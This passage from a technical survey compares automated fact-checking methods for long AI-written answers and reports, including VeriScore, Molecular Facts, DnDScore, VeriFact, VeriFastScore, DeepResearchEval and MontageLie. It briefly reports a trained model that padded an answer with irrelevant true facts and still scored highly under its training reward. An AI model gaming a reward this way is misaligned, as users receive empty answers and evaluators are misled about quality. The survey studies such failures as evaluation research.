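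The extractor's input for sentence 40 would also include sentence 75, which gives the conflicting figure of a third. But the extractor's task is to list the claims in one sentence without comparing them with other sentences, so it would pass both figures to the verifier separately.

### Use in 2026

Researchers still use VeriScore widely to evaluate and train models, often replacing its original models with newer ones. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran it with GPT-5 and made it their main measure on five benchmarks. They also used it to label the steps in a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then trained models to keep only the reliable content in their answers. This raised the average score of Llama 3.1 8B from 61.5 to 71.8. Since VeriScore supplied both the training labels and the final scores, some of the gain could reflect its quirks. Luo and colleagues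 also set *K* to the median number of supported claims, whereas Song and colleagues counted all extracted claims, so scores from the two papers are not directly comparable.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, used VeriScore to compare five training methods and found almost no significant improvement over the untrained model. To audit VeriScore, two of them labelled 300 claims. Where the two agreed, VeriScore matched their verdict 84% of the time. It was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so its scores probably understate how much of a text the evidence supports. Some of the wrong rejections may have occurred because the verifier, unlike the annotators, could not see the original sentence and its neighbours.

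The audit also raised doubts about small differences between scores. Two runs on the same responses produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. Scores also depended on the choice of *K*. The same biographies from the untrained model scored 0.442 with *K* at 5 and 0.331 with *K* at 29.

Amatya and colleagues checked the same biography claims with the same verifier, but used passages from each person's Wikipedia article as evidence instead of web search results. Precision fell by about twenty points for the models that wrote long answers. A difference in report context cannot explain that drop, because the claims had not changed.

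Amatya and colleagues also found many answers padded with true but irrelevant facts, a problem that SAFE's relevance check was meant to prevent and that Song and colleagues had never seen. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one trained model wrote that it had no information and then described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 for factuality under the model's VeriScore-based training reward. A verifier that reads only the claim cannot check whether it answers the question.

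Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered the untrained model's precision on biographies from 35.1% to 28.3%. This drop probably overstates how much irrelevant claims inflated precision, since the human annotators agreed with only 55% of the filter's removals.

Song concludes in the doctoral thesis *Advancing AI Factuality via Comprehensive Evaluation* that VeriScore is becoming less useful for telling strong models apart and works best on claims like those in Wikipedia. Deep research reports contain many other kinds of claim, and VeriScore's accuracy was 52.5% on Huang and colleagues' benchmark of report claims.

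## Molecular Facts, DnDScore and VeriFact, which write the missing context into the claim

A verifier that reads only a claim can still use context from the rest of the report if an earlier step has written it into the claim. SAFE's revision step does this for vague references. Adding context this way lets any search engine and any verifier work with a single sentence. But the rewriter has to add enough to make the claim unambiguous without adding details that were never the point of the claim, because the verifier would have to check those too.

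### Decontextuality and minimality

Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, set two requirements for a rewritten claim. The first, decontextuality, requires the claim to mean the same thing alone as the original did in its context. This often takes more than replacing a pronoun. One of their examples is "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986", from a text about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson. Replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" is not enough, because a page about someone else with that name could appear to confirm the medal.

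The second requirement, minimality, is that the rewrite should add as little as possible. Gunjal and Durrett define this in terms of evidence. If *M* is the set of rewrites that meet the first requirement, and *E*(*m*) is the set of documents that fully support a rewrite *m*, the best rewrite is:

*m*\* = argmax |*E*(*m*)| over all *m* in *M*

"Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" identifies the right person. Adding that she was born on 6 May 1957 and played for Hammarby IF would rule out, as support, every document that confirms the medal without giving her birth date and club. Nobody can count such documents in practice, so Gunjal and Durrett relied on human judgement to assess minimality, meaning whether a claim adds no more context than it needs.

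Molecular Facts calls a claim that meets both requirements a molecular fact and produces one by prompting GPT-4 Turbo twice. In the first call, the model names the claim's main subject and decides from its own knowledge whether other people or things share that name. If they do, it chooses a type of detail that would tell them apart, such as profession, birth year or location. "Charles Osgood" needs such a detail, but "Julius Robert Oppenheimer" does not. In the second call, the model reads the full response and adds the detail to the claim.

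The method assumes that each claim has only one ambiguous name. Metropolitansky and Larson also object that it relies on the model's own knowledge, which could introduce errors. A model might also fail to detect that a name is ambiguous if it has information about only one person with that name.

### A test on people who share a name

Gunjal and Durrett tested 726 claims from AI-written biographies of people who share a name, such as Dick Hanley the swimmer and Dick Hanley the footballer. A small verification model compared each claim with the Wikipedia pages of everyone who shared the name. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on the right person's page. The table compares the original claims with three kinds of rewrite. The last three columns come from human judgements of 25 claims per method.

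| Version of the claim | Accuracy | Average words | Minimal | Too much added | Still ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic claim, not rewritten | 68.7% | 7.6 | – | – | – |
| SAFE's revision prompt | 73.4% | 9.9 | 24% | 0% | 76% |
| Simple rewriting prompt | 76.2% | 15.6 | 16% | 56% | 28% |
| Molecular Facts | 74.7% | 15.0 | 52% | 24% | 24% |

All three rewrites improved accuracy, and the simple prompt improved it most. The argument for Molecular Facts is therefore its minimality. In a small sample of 25 claims, its rewrites were minimal for 13, compared with 6 for SAFE's prompt and 4 for the simple one.

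Rewriting the claims with Molecular Facts reduced true statements that the verifier matched to more than one person's page from 16.2% to 9.2% of all claims. But true statements that matched no page rose from 1.8% to 4.8%, which cancelled almost half of the gain. The verifier also still accepted 61% of the claims that humans had marked as unsupported, down from 78% before rewriting.

### How an added detail can make a true claim fail

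Suppose a response says "The album was released in 2018", and a rewriter turns this into "The 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album was released in 2018". If the evidence confirms the year but does not mention that the album is a compilation, a strict verifier will reject the claim even though the original statement was right. If the album were not a compilation, a verdict of "unsupported" would not show whether the year or the type of album was wrong.

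Gunjal and Durrett measured this risk by splitting and rewriting claims from a set of ChatGPT answers. When a rewrite contained more than one atomic claim, a model wrote an artificial article that supported the original claim but omitted one of the added facts. The verifier accepted the original and rejected the rewrite in 13.4% of cases for the simple prompt and 3.9% for SAFE's. Some of the added facts were necessary, such as "in the US" in a claim that all taxes must be paid by April 15. After removing such cases by hand, they put the share of harmful rewrites at 9.6% and 1.7%.

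At those rates, between 5 and 29 claims in a 300-claim report could fail because of an unnecessary detail, but only if the real evidence omitted that detail. Gunjal and Durrett did not run this test on their own method.

An extractor can also make the opposite error. In *DecMetrics*, Huang (2025) warns that a model may turn a false statement into a true one while splitting it. The response then gets credit for a fact that it got wrong.

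### DnDScore gives the verifier both versions

Wanner and colleagues argue that splitting and decontextualising work against each other, because decontextualising puts back facts that splitting had separated out. In their example, a text about Quentin Tarantino includes the sentence "He was one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema." Splitting produces the true claim "He was a director." Adding context turns it into "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", which is false. Rewriting every small claim this way can also produce a list of near-copies of the original sentence.

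If the program instead adds context to each sentence before splitting it, the claim "Quentin Tarantino is an American filmmaker" can appear once for every sentence about him, and each copy raises the score.

Wanner and colleagues' extraction method, DnD, produces a list of small claims and a matching list of rewrites in one model call. DnDScore then gives the verifier the evidence and both versions of each claim. The verifier judges only the small claim and uses the rewrite to see what it refers to. In one case, a rewriter described the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera as "also known as Juan Conrado Aguilar Jáuregui", which is another wrestler's name. The verifier rejected this rewrite when it was given without the small claim, but with DnDScore it accepted the true claim that Guerrera "began his wrestling career".

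The choice of method changes the score considerably. Every figure below comes from the same AI-written biographies and the same verification model.

| How the program prepares claims | Score when the verifier reads one claim alone | Score when it reads a small claim with context |
|---|---|---|
| Split only | 33.0% | 41.5%, with the original sentence |
| Split, then rewrite | 46.0% | 46.4%, with the rewritten claim |
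| Rewrite the sentence, then split | 44.6% | 61.5%, with the rewritten sentence |
| DnD | 35.9% for small claims, 47.7% for rewrites | 51.6%, with the rewritten claim |

The first row is close to a controlled test of report context during verification, since the claims, evidence and model stay the same. Showing the verifier the original sentence raised the score by 8.5 points, but without human labels it is unclear whether the higher score is more accurate.

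When the verifier received DnD's rewrites as context for the small claims, 16.5% of verdicts changed from false to true and only 0.5% from true to false. Many of these changes were probably corrections, such as accepting "She has appeared in several television series" once the context identified "she" as Susan Sarandon. But the imbalance is also a reason for caution, because added context can make a verifier too lenient. One rewrite called Prince Daniel of Sweden a sibling of Prince Carl Philip, and the verifier accepted it, although Daniel is Carl Philip's brother-in-law.

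TriQua, the method behind the earlier example of France's population, keeps the context but scores it separately. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger store a claim as a core statement with a list of qualifiers. In the France example, the core is that the country has a population of 64.5 million, and the qualifiers give the year and the excluded territories. The verifier checks them together and marks any part that is wrong, so a claim with the wrong year loses one point out of three instead of failing entirely. On ChatGPT's biographies, scores differed from human scores by an average of 8.2 points with this method and 9.2 points when each claim passed or failed as a whole.

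Splitting may be unnecessary for short claims. When Liu, Thoma and Rettinger supplied the evidence directly, a model that judged each claim whole had an F1 of 87.6%, compared with 83.5% for the same model using TriQua. With a larger model, the difference was 0.3 points.

### VeriFact looks for lost conditions and relations

For *VeriFact*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked four annotators to examine 451 facts that SAFE had extracted from chatbot answers. The annotators marked 12.7% as incomplete. Of these, 38% contained something ambiguous, 51% omitted a condition and 6% left out one side of a comparison. Resolving every ambiguous name would therefore leave most of the incomplete facts unchanged.

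In one example, an answer says that gold could lose 20–50% or more of its value if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. SAFE extracted "The price of gold could drop by 20-50% or more", which is a much stronger prediction.

The annotators also looked for missing facts, by which Liu, Zhang and colleagues mean relations that no extracted claim expresses. For example, an extractor can record two events correctly but omit that one caused the other. SAFE extracted an average of 24.5 facts per answer and missed an average of 1.24 such relations.

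VeriFact adds a repair stage to SAFE's extraction method:

1. Three models separately read each fact with its context. They decide whether it is incomplete, what kind of information it lacks and why. One positive answer is enough to flag the fact.
2. A program matches the extracted facts against the wording of the answer and finds passages that none of them cover. The models decide whether such a passage expresses a relation of time, cause or condition, and check that no other fact already includes it.
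3. A model reads the question, the answer and the flagged fact, then adds the missing context. For a missing relation, it writes a new fact.
4. The verifier judges each fact using passages from web pages found through Google Search.

Accepting a flag from any of the three models caught 89% of the incomplete facts and 85% of the missing ones. It also produced false alarms, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues consider a minor concern because a fact can remain correct after an unnecessary rewrite. The Blackpink example suggests the concern is more serious, because even a correct addition can cause a claim to lose its support.

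For the main test, Liu, Zhang and colleagues chose answers on which SAFE made many of these errors. On these answers, 22.5% of VeriFact's facts were incomplete, compared with 41.7% for the next-best method and 56.7% for SAFE. VeriFact missed 0.76 relations per answer, while SAFE missed 1.22. VeriFact also covered 87.1% of the facts that human annotators had written, compared with 77.5% for SAFE.

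These gains may be somewhat inflated. GPT-4o judged which facts were incomplete, and it was also one of VeriFact's three detectors. A version without GPT-4o still had only 26.3% incomplete facts, so this overlap explains little of the gain. The older methods also ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is weaker than VeriFact's detectors, and this may have inflated the gains more than the overlap did.

Completing the facts by hand changed the verdict on 24.9% of them. Supported verdicts became much less common and contradicted verdicts more common, the reverse of what happened with DnDScore. The type of context added may explain the difference. Adding a name to a claim about one person makes it easier to match with that person's page, whereas adding a condition narrows the claim and can rule out evidence that seemed to support it. The two studies also used different texts, evidence and verifiers, and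 neither had people check whether the new verdicts were right.

### FactRBench

Liu, Zhang and colleagues released VeriFact with FactRBench, a set of 1,096 prompts from chatbot users and Reddit forums. Each prompt has a list of reference facts taken from human answers or from four AI models' answers. Recall is the share of these facts that a response includes, so it does not depend on a fixed target such as the *K* in F1@K. When asked why English was not the official language of the United States, Llama 3.1 70B replied that the country had no official language but did not explain why. Its answer scored 100% for precision and 34% for recall.

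The benchmark also stores web pages, so researchers can test different models against the same evidence. The same verifier checked one set of facts from Qwen 2.5 32B's answers against a live Google search and against the stored pages. It found support for 76% of the facts with the live search and 60% with the stored pages, while the share of undecided facts rose from 18% to 38%.

### How often lost context changes a verdict

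Metropolitansky and Larson applied their test, which compares the verdicts on a claim with and without its full context, to Claimify and three other extractors. They took the answers from Microsoft Copilot and used the same GPT-4o model throughout. The third column below gives the share of claims whose two verdicts differed when the evidence came from Google. The last column gives the share of claims that followed from the source sentence, its context and the question.

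| Extractor | Context for rewriting | Verdict differs | Follows from the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | Five preceding sentences | 11.5% | 99.0% |
| VeriScore | Three sentences before and one after | 11.9% | 99.2% |
| SAFE | The full answer | 12.5% | 96.6% |
| DnD | The paragraph | 13.0% | 89.1% |

Adding context changed the verdict on roughly one claim in eight. Some of these verdicts may have changed because the fuller version was harder to support, as with the Blackpink album. For another 8% to 10% of claims, both versions passed, but the evidence for the short version did not support the full one, as in the earlier example of the two men called Miller.

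The test showed no apparent benefit from giving SAFE the full answer, but it could not have detected one, because Metropolitansky and Larson built the fullest version of each claim using only the five preceding sentences as context. If an essential condition appeared 28 sentences earlier, both versions of the claim would omit it and their verdicts could agree.

The last column shows that rewriting can change what a text says. About 11% of DnD's claims did not follow from the source. Almost all of VeriScore's claims did, but they covered only 56% of the checkable details, compared with 88% for Claimify. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger also found that VeriScore sometimes added information not in the source.

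Claimify first removes unverifiable content, then resolves ambiguity, and finally splits the sentence into claims. It can put inferred context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so readers can see what the model added.

Metropolitansky and Larson expect that a longer window might help, especially with lists. The item "Investing in renewable energy sources" could be advice or a description of what a company has done. Only the introduction to the list would make clear which is meant, and in a long list the introduction may be more than five sentences before the item.

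### What a narrow rewriter would miss in the relapse report

Sentence 40 of the invented report states that "the drug" halved relapses in "this group". With the settings from Metropolitansky and Larson's experiments, Claimify would search sentences 35 to 39 for the drug's name and a description of the patients, find neither and probably discard the sentence. Reading nine preceding sentences would add the name, zelmarin, from sentence 31, but not the description of the patients in sentence 12. DnD would find the name only if sentence 31 were in the same paragraph as sentence 40.

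A better model would not solve this problem, because the information is missing from its input. It could leave the claim vague or guess, and a guess might name an older drug from its training data. Later steps could not supply the missing information either. DnDScore can prevent a true claim from being rejected because of a wrong addition, but it cannot give the verifier a name that was missing from the rewriter's input. Han and colleagues similarly criticize DeepScholar-Bench, a citation checker, because its sliding window misses links between distant sentences.

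Molecular Facts reads the full text in its second call, so it could find the drug's name, zelmarin. But it was designed to handle one ambiguity, and "this group" is a second. VeriFact suits this sentence better because it looks specifically for omitted conditions, so it could add both the drug's name and the description of the patients. However, if its three detectors each read a 9,200-token report for each of 300 claims, that step alone would use about 8.3 million input tokens.

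A rewriter with the full report would still have to choose what to include. The description of the patients is essential because the result applies only to them. Adding that the trial lasted two years is unnecessary and could cause the verifier to reject a source that confirms the result without giving the trial's length.

Even a perfect rewrite of a claim would not point the verifier to source 14 or reveal the conflicting figure in sentence 75. The relations VeriFact adds could expose some false accounts built from true claims, but only where the report states the relation and the models detect it.

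## FaStFact, VeriFastScore and DeepResearchEval, which read a chunk or a whole answer at once

SAFE and VeriFact give a model the full text again for every claim. Batch extraction takes less computation because one model call reads the shared context once and extracts claims from several sentences. The model can use names and conditions from that context in every claim it writes. FaStFact extracts claims from a chunk of an answer, VeriFastScore from a whole answer of a few hundred words, and DeepResearchEval from one part of a full report.

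### One call for a whole answer

Rajendhran and colleagues built VeriFastScore to replace the 60 or so model calls and searches that VeriScore needs for an average answer. VeriFastScore searches first and extracts claims afterwards:

1. It sends each sentence of the answer to Google and collects the top ten results.
2. It pools the snippets from all these searches, which come to about 4,000 tokens.
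3. A fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B reads the whole answer and the pool, then lists the claims and marks each one as supported or unsupported.

Because the search comes first, the queries still contain vague references. In the invented report on a relapsing illness, the query for sentence 40 would be "The drug halved relapses in this group", which names neither zelmarin nor the patients. But the pool would also contain the results for sentence 31, which names zelmarin, and the model could use those to judge the claim from sentence 40. VeriScore can't do this because it compares each claim only with that claim's own search results.

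Reading the whole answer can also produce better claims. One answer listed the difficulties of navigating a rainforest, including unpredictable weather that can bring sudden rainstorms. VeriScore extracted the claim "Navigating a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms", while VeriFastScore attributed the rainstorms to the weather. In a discussion of the short story "Araby", VeriScore's claim that "the chimney" symbolizes an unreachable goal didn't name the story, while VeriFastScore's did. But reading the whole answer can also introduce errors. VeriFastScore sometimes joined unrelated clauses into a cause and effect that the answer never stated.

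The average time per answer fell from 21.4 to 13.5 seconds for searching and from 83.0 to 9.5 seconds for extraction and verification. Searching now takes more than half of the total time. Rajendhran and colleagues report an overall speed-up of 6.6 times, but these averages give a ratio of only 4.5. The higher figure may be an average of the ratios for individual answers.

### Accuracy or imitation

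Rajendhran and colleagues trained VeriFastScore on about 8,900 answers, using VeriScore's claims and verdicts as the correct output. On new answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.80 with VeriScore's. When they averaged the scores for each of 12 language models, the correlation rose to 0.94. GPT-4o, prompted with three worked examples instead of being trained for the task, reached a correlation of only 0.33 and found no claims in 29% of the answers.

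Agreement on individual claims was lower. VeriFastScore reproduced 66% of VeriScore's claims with the same verdict and 18% with the opposite verdict, and it missed 15%. The two programs therefore agreed on about 79% of the claims that both found. Errors in both directions can cancel out in an average, which helps explain why the programs agree much more closely on the ranking of models than on individual verdicts.

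These figures measure agreement with VeriScore rather than accuracy, because VeriScore supplied both the training labels and the reference scores. A model that learned VeriScore's mistakes would score higher than one that corrected them. One possible mistake appears in an example of the training format, which marks the claim that Magna Carta is officially known as the "Great Charter" as unsupported, even though several snippets in the pool give that name. VeriScore judged each claim against only the search results for that claim, so those snippets may have entered the pool through searches for other claims. The label may also reflect a strict reading of "officially".

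The first author manually checked 401 of VeriFastScore's claims from 21 answers. None of the claims was invented, but 8.5% of the verdicts did not fit the evidence. In about three-quarters of these errors, the model wrongly accepted a claim, often because a snippet covered the same topic but a different time or place. This check is better evidence than the correlation, but only one person did it, and they compared the verdicts only with the pooled snippets.

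Wang and colleagues come closer to settling the question by testing both programs against human labels. On average across five groups of general answers, both programs gave verdicts on about 85% of the labelled sentences. VeriFastScore's balanced accuracy was 66.9%, against 69.5% for VeriScore running on GPT-4o-mini. On two sets of scientific answers the gap was about seven points, although VeriScore gave verdicts on far fewer of those sentences. VeriFastScore therefore learned much of what VeriScore can do on familiar material but less elsewhere, and VeriScore itself is only moderately accurate.

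VeriFastScore's missed claims are a particular concern for long reports. In the hand check, it missed claims in about six of the 21 answers, and in half of those it extracted claims only from the last few sentences. Its training answers averaged 300 to 370 tokens, while the Gemini reports that Fan and colleagues collected averaged about 9,200. Searching at the same rate for a report of that length would also return roughly 100,000 tokens of snippets.

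### Chunks, and verdicts without a search

*FaStFact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) keeps extraction and verification separate but makes fewer calls in each. A model extracts claims from a chunk of the answer instead of a single sentence. It then tries to judge each claim from its own knowledge, and the program searches only for claims on which the model is not confident. For those claims, FaStFact collects text from full web pages, since snippets often contain too little evidence.

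Skipping the search saves money on well-known facts but suits deep research reports less well, because people request them partly to learn about recent events that a model's training data may not cover. A model that had never encountered zelmarin should search before judging the relapse claim. But if the chunk did not name the drug, the model might assume the claim was about an older drug and confidently judge it without searching.

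In Wang and colleagues' test with GPT-4o-mini, FaStFact checked about 17 claims per answer and made fewer than five requests for web pages, which suggests that it judged most claims using the model's own knowledge. It used 23 model calls per answer, about half as many as VeriScore.

### Five programs on the same answers

Wang and colleagues ran this test to evaluate their own program, ElementCheck, which checks sentences without first splitting them into small claims. One model call takes the user's question and a list of the answer's sentences, removes the unverifiable sentences, and replaces vague references in the rest, using the whole list as context. ElementCheck then identifies the pairs of entities that each sentence connects, such as a person and a discovery, and draws them as a graph.

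If the graph is connected and compact, the verifier judges the sentence as a whole. If the graph is spread out or disconnected, the verifier judges each pair, with the full sentence as context. For any pair that remains uncertain, ElementCheck writes a more specific claim and searches again.

The main dataset has 380 answers, averaging 465 words and 31 sentences each. Wang and colleagues built it from the benchmark that Wan and colleagues released with FaStFact, by matching human-labelled claims to the sentences they came from. The answers in the two scientific datasets are much shorter. In the table, coverage is the share of labelled sentences that received a verdict, and the combined score is coverage multiplied by balanced accuracy. Coverage, balanced accuracy and the combined score are averages over the three datasets, while the last two columns give averages per answer on the main dataset.

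| Program | Coverage | Balanced accuracy | Combined score | Model calls | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 96.4% | 53.5% | 51.6 | 125 | 94 |
| VeriScore | 73.5% | 64.5% | 47.4 | 45 | 34 |
| VeriFastScore | 87.9% | 58.4% | 51.3 | 57 | 20 |
| FaStFact | 44.1% | 59.1% | 26.1 | 23 | 5 |
| ElementCheck | 80.9% | 64.8% | 52.4 | 26 | 21 |

VeriFastScore used its own fine-tuned model, and the others used GPT-4o-mini. The 57 calls listed for VeriFastScore are hard to reconcile with its single-call design. For FaStFact, the last column counts requests for web pages.

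The table does not show that reading more of an answer improves accuracy. SAFE reads the full answer when it revises a claim but has the lowest balanced accuracy, while VeriScore reads a few sentences and almost matches ElementCheck. The programs also differ in how they split claims, search and combine verdicts, so report context is only one possible explanation for any gap.

The scoring method may favour ElementCheck. Its verdicts already belong to sentences, but Wang and colleagues had to match the other programs' claims to sentences by similarity of meaning, and they discarded weak matches. If a program added a name and a condition from elsewhere in the answer because its verifier needed them, the claim could look less like its source sentence and fail to match. The program could then lose coverage.

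To remove the effect of coverage, Wang and colleagues also compared three programs on 2,468 sentences that all three had judged. VeriScore's balanced accuracy was 74.4%, ElementCheck's 73.8% and FaStFact's 65.1%. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. When the programs also had to distinguish refuted sentences from unproven ones, ElementCheck scored 57.1% and VeriScore 51.8%.

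Scores depended heavily on the model used. FaStFact's coverage rose from 44% with GPT-4o-mini to 86% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its combined score almost doubled. VeriScore's combined score ranged from 35.6 with GPT-5.1 to 54.1 with Qwen3-235B. A ranking of these programs with one model may not hold with another.

### More evidence, with the answer unchanged

Wang and colleagues also varied the evidence and kept the rest of ElementCheck the same. For this test, they turned off the graph's control over which sentences got a second check. The figures are balanced accuracy on the main dataset with GPT-4o-mini.

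| Evidence | One search | With a second, targeted search |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten snippets | 55.3% | 70.5% |
| Top twenty snippets | 53.9% | 67.0% |
| Five passages from full web pages | 51.1% | 65.6% |

Longer evidence lowered accuracy in both columns, and Wang and colleagues suggest that irrelevant text interfered with verification. The second search helped far more than any change in the amount of evidence. With ten snippets, it raised the share of unsupported sentences that ElementCheck caught from 16% to 52%.

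Replacing FaStFact's web pages with ten search snippets had a similar but smaller effect, raising its balanced accuracy from 64.3% to 65.0%. These results are evidence against the idea that FaStFact's longer evidence makes it more accurate, at least on answers like these. They are weaker evidence about reading whole documents, because the page-based version of ElementCheck gave the verifier only five passages, chosen by a keyword ranking. A claim about one group of patients in a trial might depend on a table that such a ranking would miss.

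### Splitting a full report into parts

The answers in those tests are much shorter than deep research reports. *DeepResearchEval*, from January 2026, applies a similar approach to full reports. Average report length reached 51,800 characters for one of the nine systems it covers. GPT-5-mini first divides each report into logical parts, with instructions to keep headings with the text that follows, keep sentences from the same section together and avoid one-sentence parts. This shortens each input and lets the program check several parts in parallel.

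An agent, also based on GPT-5-mini, then receives one part and the user's original request. It selects the main statements that public sources could confirm, especially those about numbers, dates, events and people. For each one it searches the web and can open pages, within a limit of 30 turns. It labels the statement "Right", "Wrong" or "Unknown", whether or not the report cites a source for it. Unlike the verifiers in VeriScore and SAFE, the agent still has the surrounding text when it labels a statement.

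The agent does not try to check every statement. It assessed an average of 87 statements in Gemini's reports and 46 in OpenAI's. The OpenAI figure is less than half the 109 cited claims per report that Fan and colleagues counted in an earlier OpenAI set. The published share of right statements, from 58.9% for Perplexity to 82.3% for Manus, therefore covers only the statements the checker chose. If it tends to choose claims that are easy to look up, the score could be higher than the share for the whole report.

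Four experts labelled 80 statements, and the agent agreed with them on 73% when "Wrong" and "Unknown" were treated as one label. A human expert using GPT-5.2 then reviewed 20 disagreements and sided with the agent in 14. In one of these, a report gave the training time of the model DeepSeek-V3 as "2,788M" GPU hours, a thousand times the correct figure of 2.788 million, and the first human label had missed the error. In another case, where the reviewer sided against the agent, the agent had found a source with the exact price range that a report gave for medical triage software but still chose "Unknown" because it required a more authoritative source.

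The review suggests that 73% understates the agent's accuracy, but doesn't show by how much. The reviewer worked with a model from the same company as the checker, which could have biased the decisions in the agent's favour. Nobody reviewed the statements on which the agent and the experts agreed, and some of those verdicts could also be wrong.

*DeepResearchEval* does not test what the agent loses at the boundaries between parts. Suppose the program puts sentences 30 to 45 of the relapse report, about treatments, in one part. The agent would see zelmarin in sentence 31 and the citation in sentence 33, but not a reference list at the end of the report, so it would have to search for source 14. It would also lack the description of the patients in sentence 12. Unless the user's request included that description, the agent could find the trial's overall result, a reduction of a fifth, and label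 a true statement "Wrong".

A boundary between sentences 33 and 40 would be worse, because the agent might also lose the drug's name. In either case, the conflicting figure in sentence 75 would probably go to a separate agent, and no step compares the two figures. Across the nine systems, "Unknown" was about two and a half times as common as "Wrong". Some of the "Unknown" statements may have lacked context from another part of the report, but others had little public evidence. Checking the same statements with the report divided differently would help separate the two causes.

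### A full-report judge and a narrow verifier

*CompareDR*, a benchmark from late 2026, compares reports written for the same task and checks only claims that could change the assessment. When it scores a single report, the judge, GPT-5.5, reads the full text and can request a check if a score depends on an uncertain fact. For each request, the judge must copy the exact passage, write one narrow question and explain how the answer could affect the score.

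A smaller DeepSeek model verifies each claim. It receives the claim with its surrounding paragraph, the question, and passages from the sources cited in that paragraph. If these are not enough, the program searches for other sources. The model judges separately whether the cited source supports the claim and whether the claim is true, so a bad citation is still marked as bad even if the program later finds a better source.

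For sentence 40 of the relapse report, a judge that had read sentences 12 and 31 could ask whether zelmarin halved relapses in adults with at least two relapses in the past year. The verifier would then know the drug and the patient group without reading the full report. The program might still miss the citation, because it collects links only from the paragraph or table row that contains the quoted passage. If sentence 33 were in a different paragraph, the program would miss source 14 and have to rely on the wider search.

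The verification step did not improve the system's agreement with human reviewers. The system chose the same report as a human reviewer, or agreed on a tie, in 69 of 80 comparisons, with or without the findings from verification. These comparisons test the system's preference between reports, not the accuracy of its factual verdicts, and correcting a single claim will rarely change which of two long reports is better.

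Individual scores did change. One report on removing alcohol from wine described equipment called a spinning cone column but cited a study of a different process. The verifier found the mismatch, and the judge lowered the report's evidence score from 4 to 3 out of 5. An audit also found errors that the system introduced, including cases where it lowered a score because it could not open a source.

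## MontageLie, a test built from true sentences that add up to a false account

FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore judge each claim separately and then combine the verdicts into one score. A misleading text can still get a perfect score, because a writer can arrange true statements to imply something false. *JANUS* (2026), a benchmark of how language models distort facts to serve a goal, cites psychological research on this practice, known as "paltering", and on how the order of arguments changes what readers conclude.

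Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built MontageLie to test for one version of the problem, in which true events are told in the wrong order. The name comes from montage, the film technique of rearranging real scenes to create a new meaning.

### Why separate verdicts miss the error

In the shortest MontageLie example, Mike hit Amy, the couple broke up, and Amy later went to the movies with John. The misleading version puts the trip to the movies first, then the violence and the break-up. A reader would probably conclude that Mike hit Amy because she had gone out with John, which shifts some of the blame onto her. All three events happened, so a program that checks them one by one finds support for each.

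Reordering the facts doesn't change how many there are or how many are supported, so FActScore's formula gives both versions the same score. VeriFact's search for missed relations would not help either, because the misleading story never states that Mike acted out of jealousy and only implies it through the order of the sentences.

### How the test works

Zheng and colleagues started with 637 summaries of literary texts and 666 recaps of television episodes. The source texts averaged about 4,200 words and the summaries about 260. They produced the lies in three steps:

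1. GPT-4o-mini split a summary into a list of events in chronological order.
2. An algorithm shuffled the list by a chosen amount.
3. GPT-4o-mini wrote the new version one event at a time, with the instruction that each event happened after the ones before it. When the model received the whole list at once, it often failed to keep the shuffled order.

The amount of shuffling is the share of event pairs that are in the wrong order. For *n* events:

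shuffle degree = (reversed pairs) / (*n*(*n* − 1) / 2)

In the story about Amy, two of the three pairs are reversed, which gives 67%. The test has four difficulty levels, and the lies with the fewest reversed pairs are the hardest to detect.

| Level | Share of pairs reversed | Reversed pairs in a story with ten events |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80–90% | 36–40 of 45 |
| Medium | 55–65% | 25–29 of 45 |
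| Hard | 30–40% | 14–18 of 45 |
| Extreme | 5–15% | 3–6 of 45 |

GPT-4o-mini also rephrased every correct summary and every lie with a different narrative technique, such as a flashback. Some correct texts mention a later event first without changing when it happened, so a program cannot pass the test just by comparing sentence order. Each of the 1,303 sets contains two correct texts and eight lies.

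Two people, one of them an author of the paper, checked 200 of the lies. They found that 197 changed the meaning of the summary and 199 left its events intact. They did not assess whether the new order implied a false cause, so some of the lies may be wrong only about the order of events.

### Reading the whole text was not enough

The table shows the AUC-ROC of some of the methods. This is the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen correct text higher than a randomly chosen lie, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect method would reach 100%. The last row is Zheng and colleagues' own method, DoveScore.

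| Method | What it judges | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole text | 68.8% | 66.4% | 63.2% | 58.6% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | Whole text | 65.8% | 65.8% | 63.1% | 59.2% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Whole text | 61.1% | 60.9% | 58.4% | 54.4% | 58.7% |
| AlignScore | One sentence at a time | 56.5% | 56.9% | 56.8% | 56.3% | 56.6% |
| FActScore with GPT-4o-mini | One fact at a time | 50.9% | 51.1% | 50.2% | 49.7% | 50.5% |
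| DoveScore with GPT-4o-mini | Each fact, then their order | 69.1% | 68.3% | 65.8% | 57.9% | 65.3% |

FActScore performed at chance level, as expected from its formula, giving high scores to both correct texts and lies. The same model did almost 14 points better when given the full source and the full text together. But it still got about 36 of every 100 comparisons wrong, even though its input contained everything it needed.

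The instructions probably explain part of this. Zheng and colleagues asked the whole-text judges to score from 1 to 5 how well the source supported the text's statements, with a penalty for invented facts. The instructions did not mention order or cause, so a judge that followed them literally would give most of the lies a high score. A five-point scale also produces many ties, which pull the result towards 50%. The test therefore shows that access to the whole text is not enough when the method never checks relations between events. It leaves open whether the models could have checked them, because Zheng and colleagues did not try a whole-text judge told to compare the order of events.

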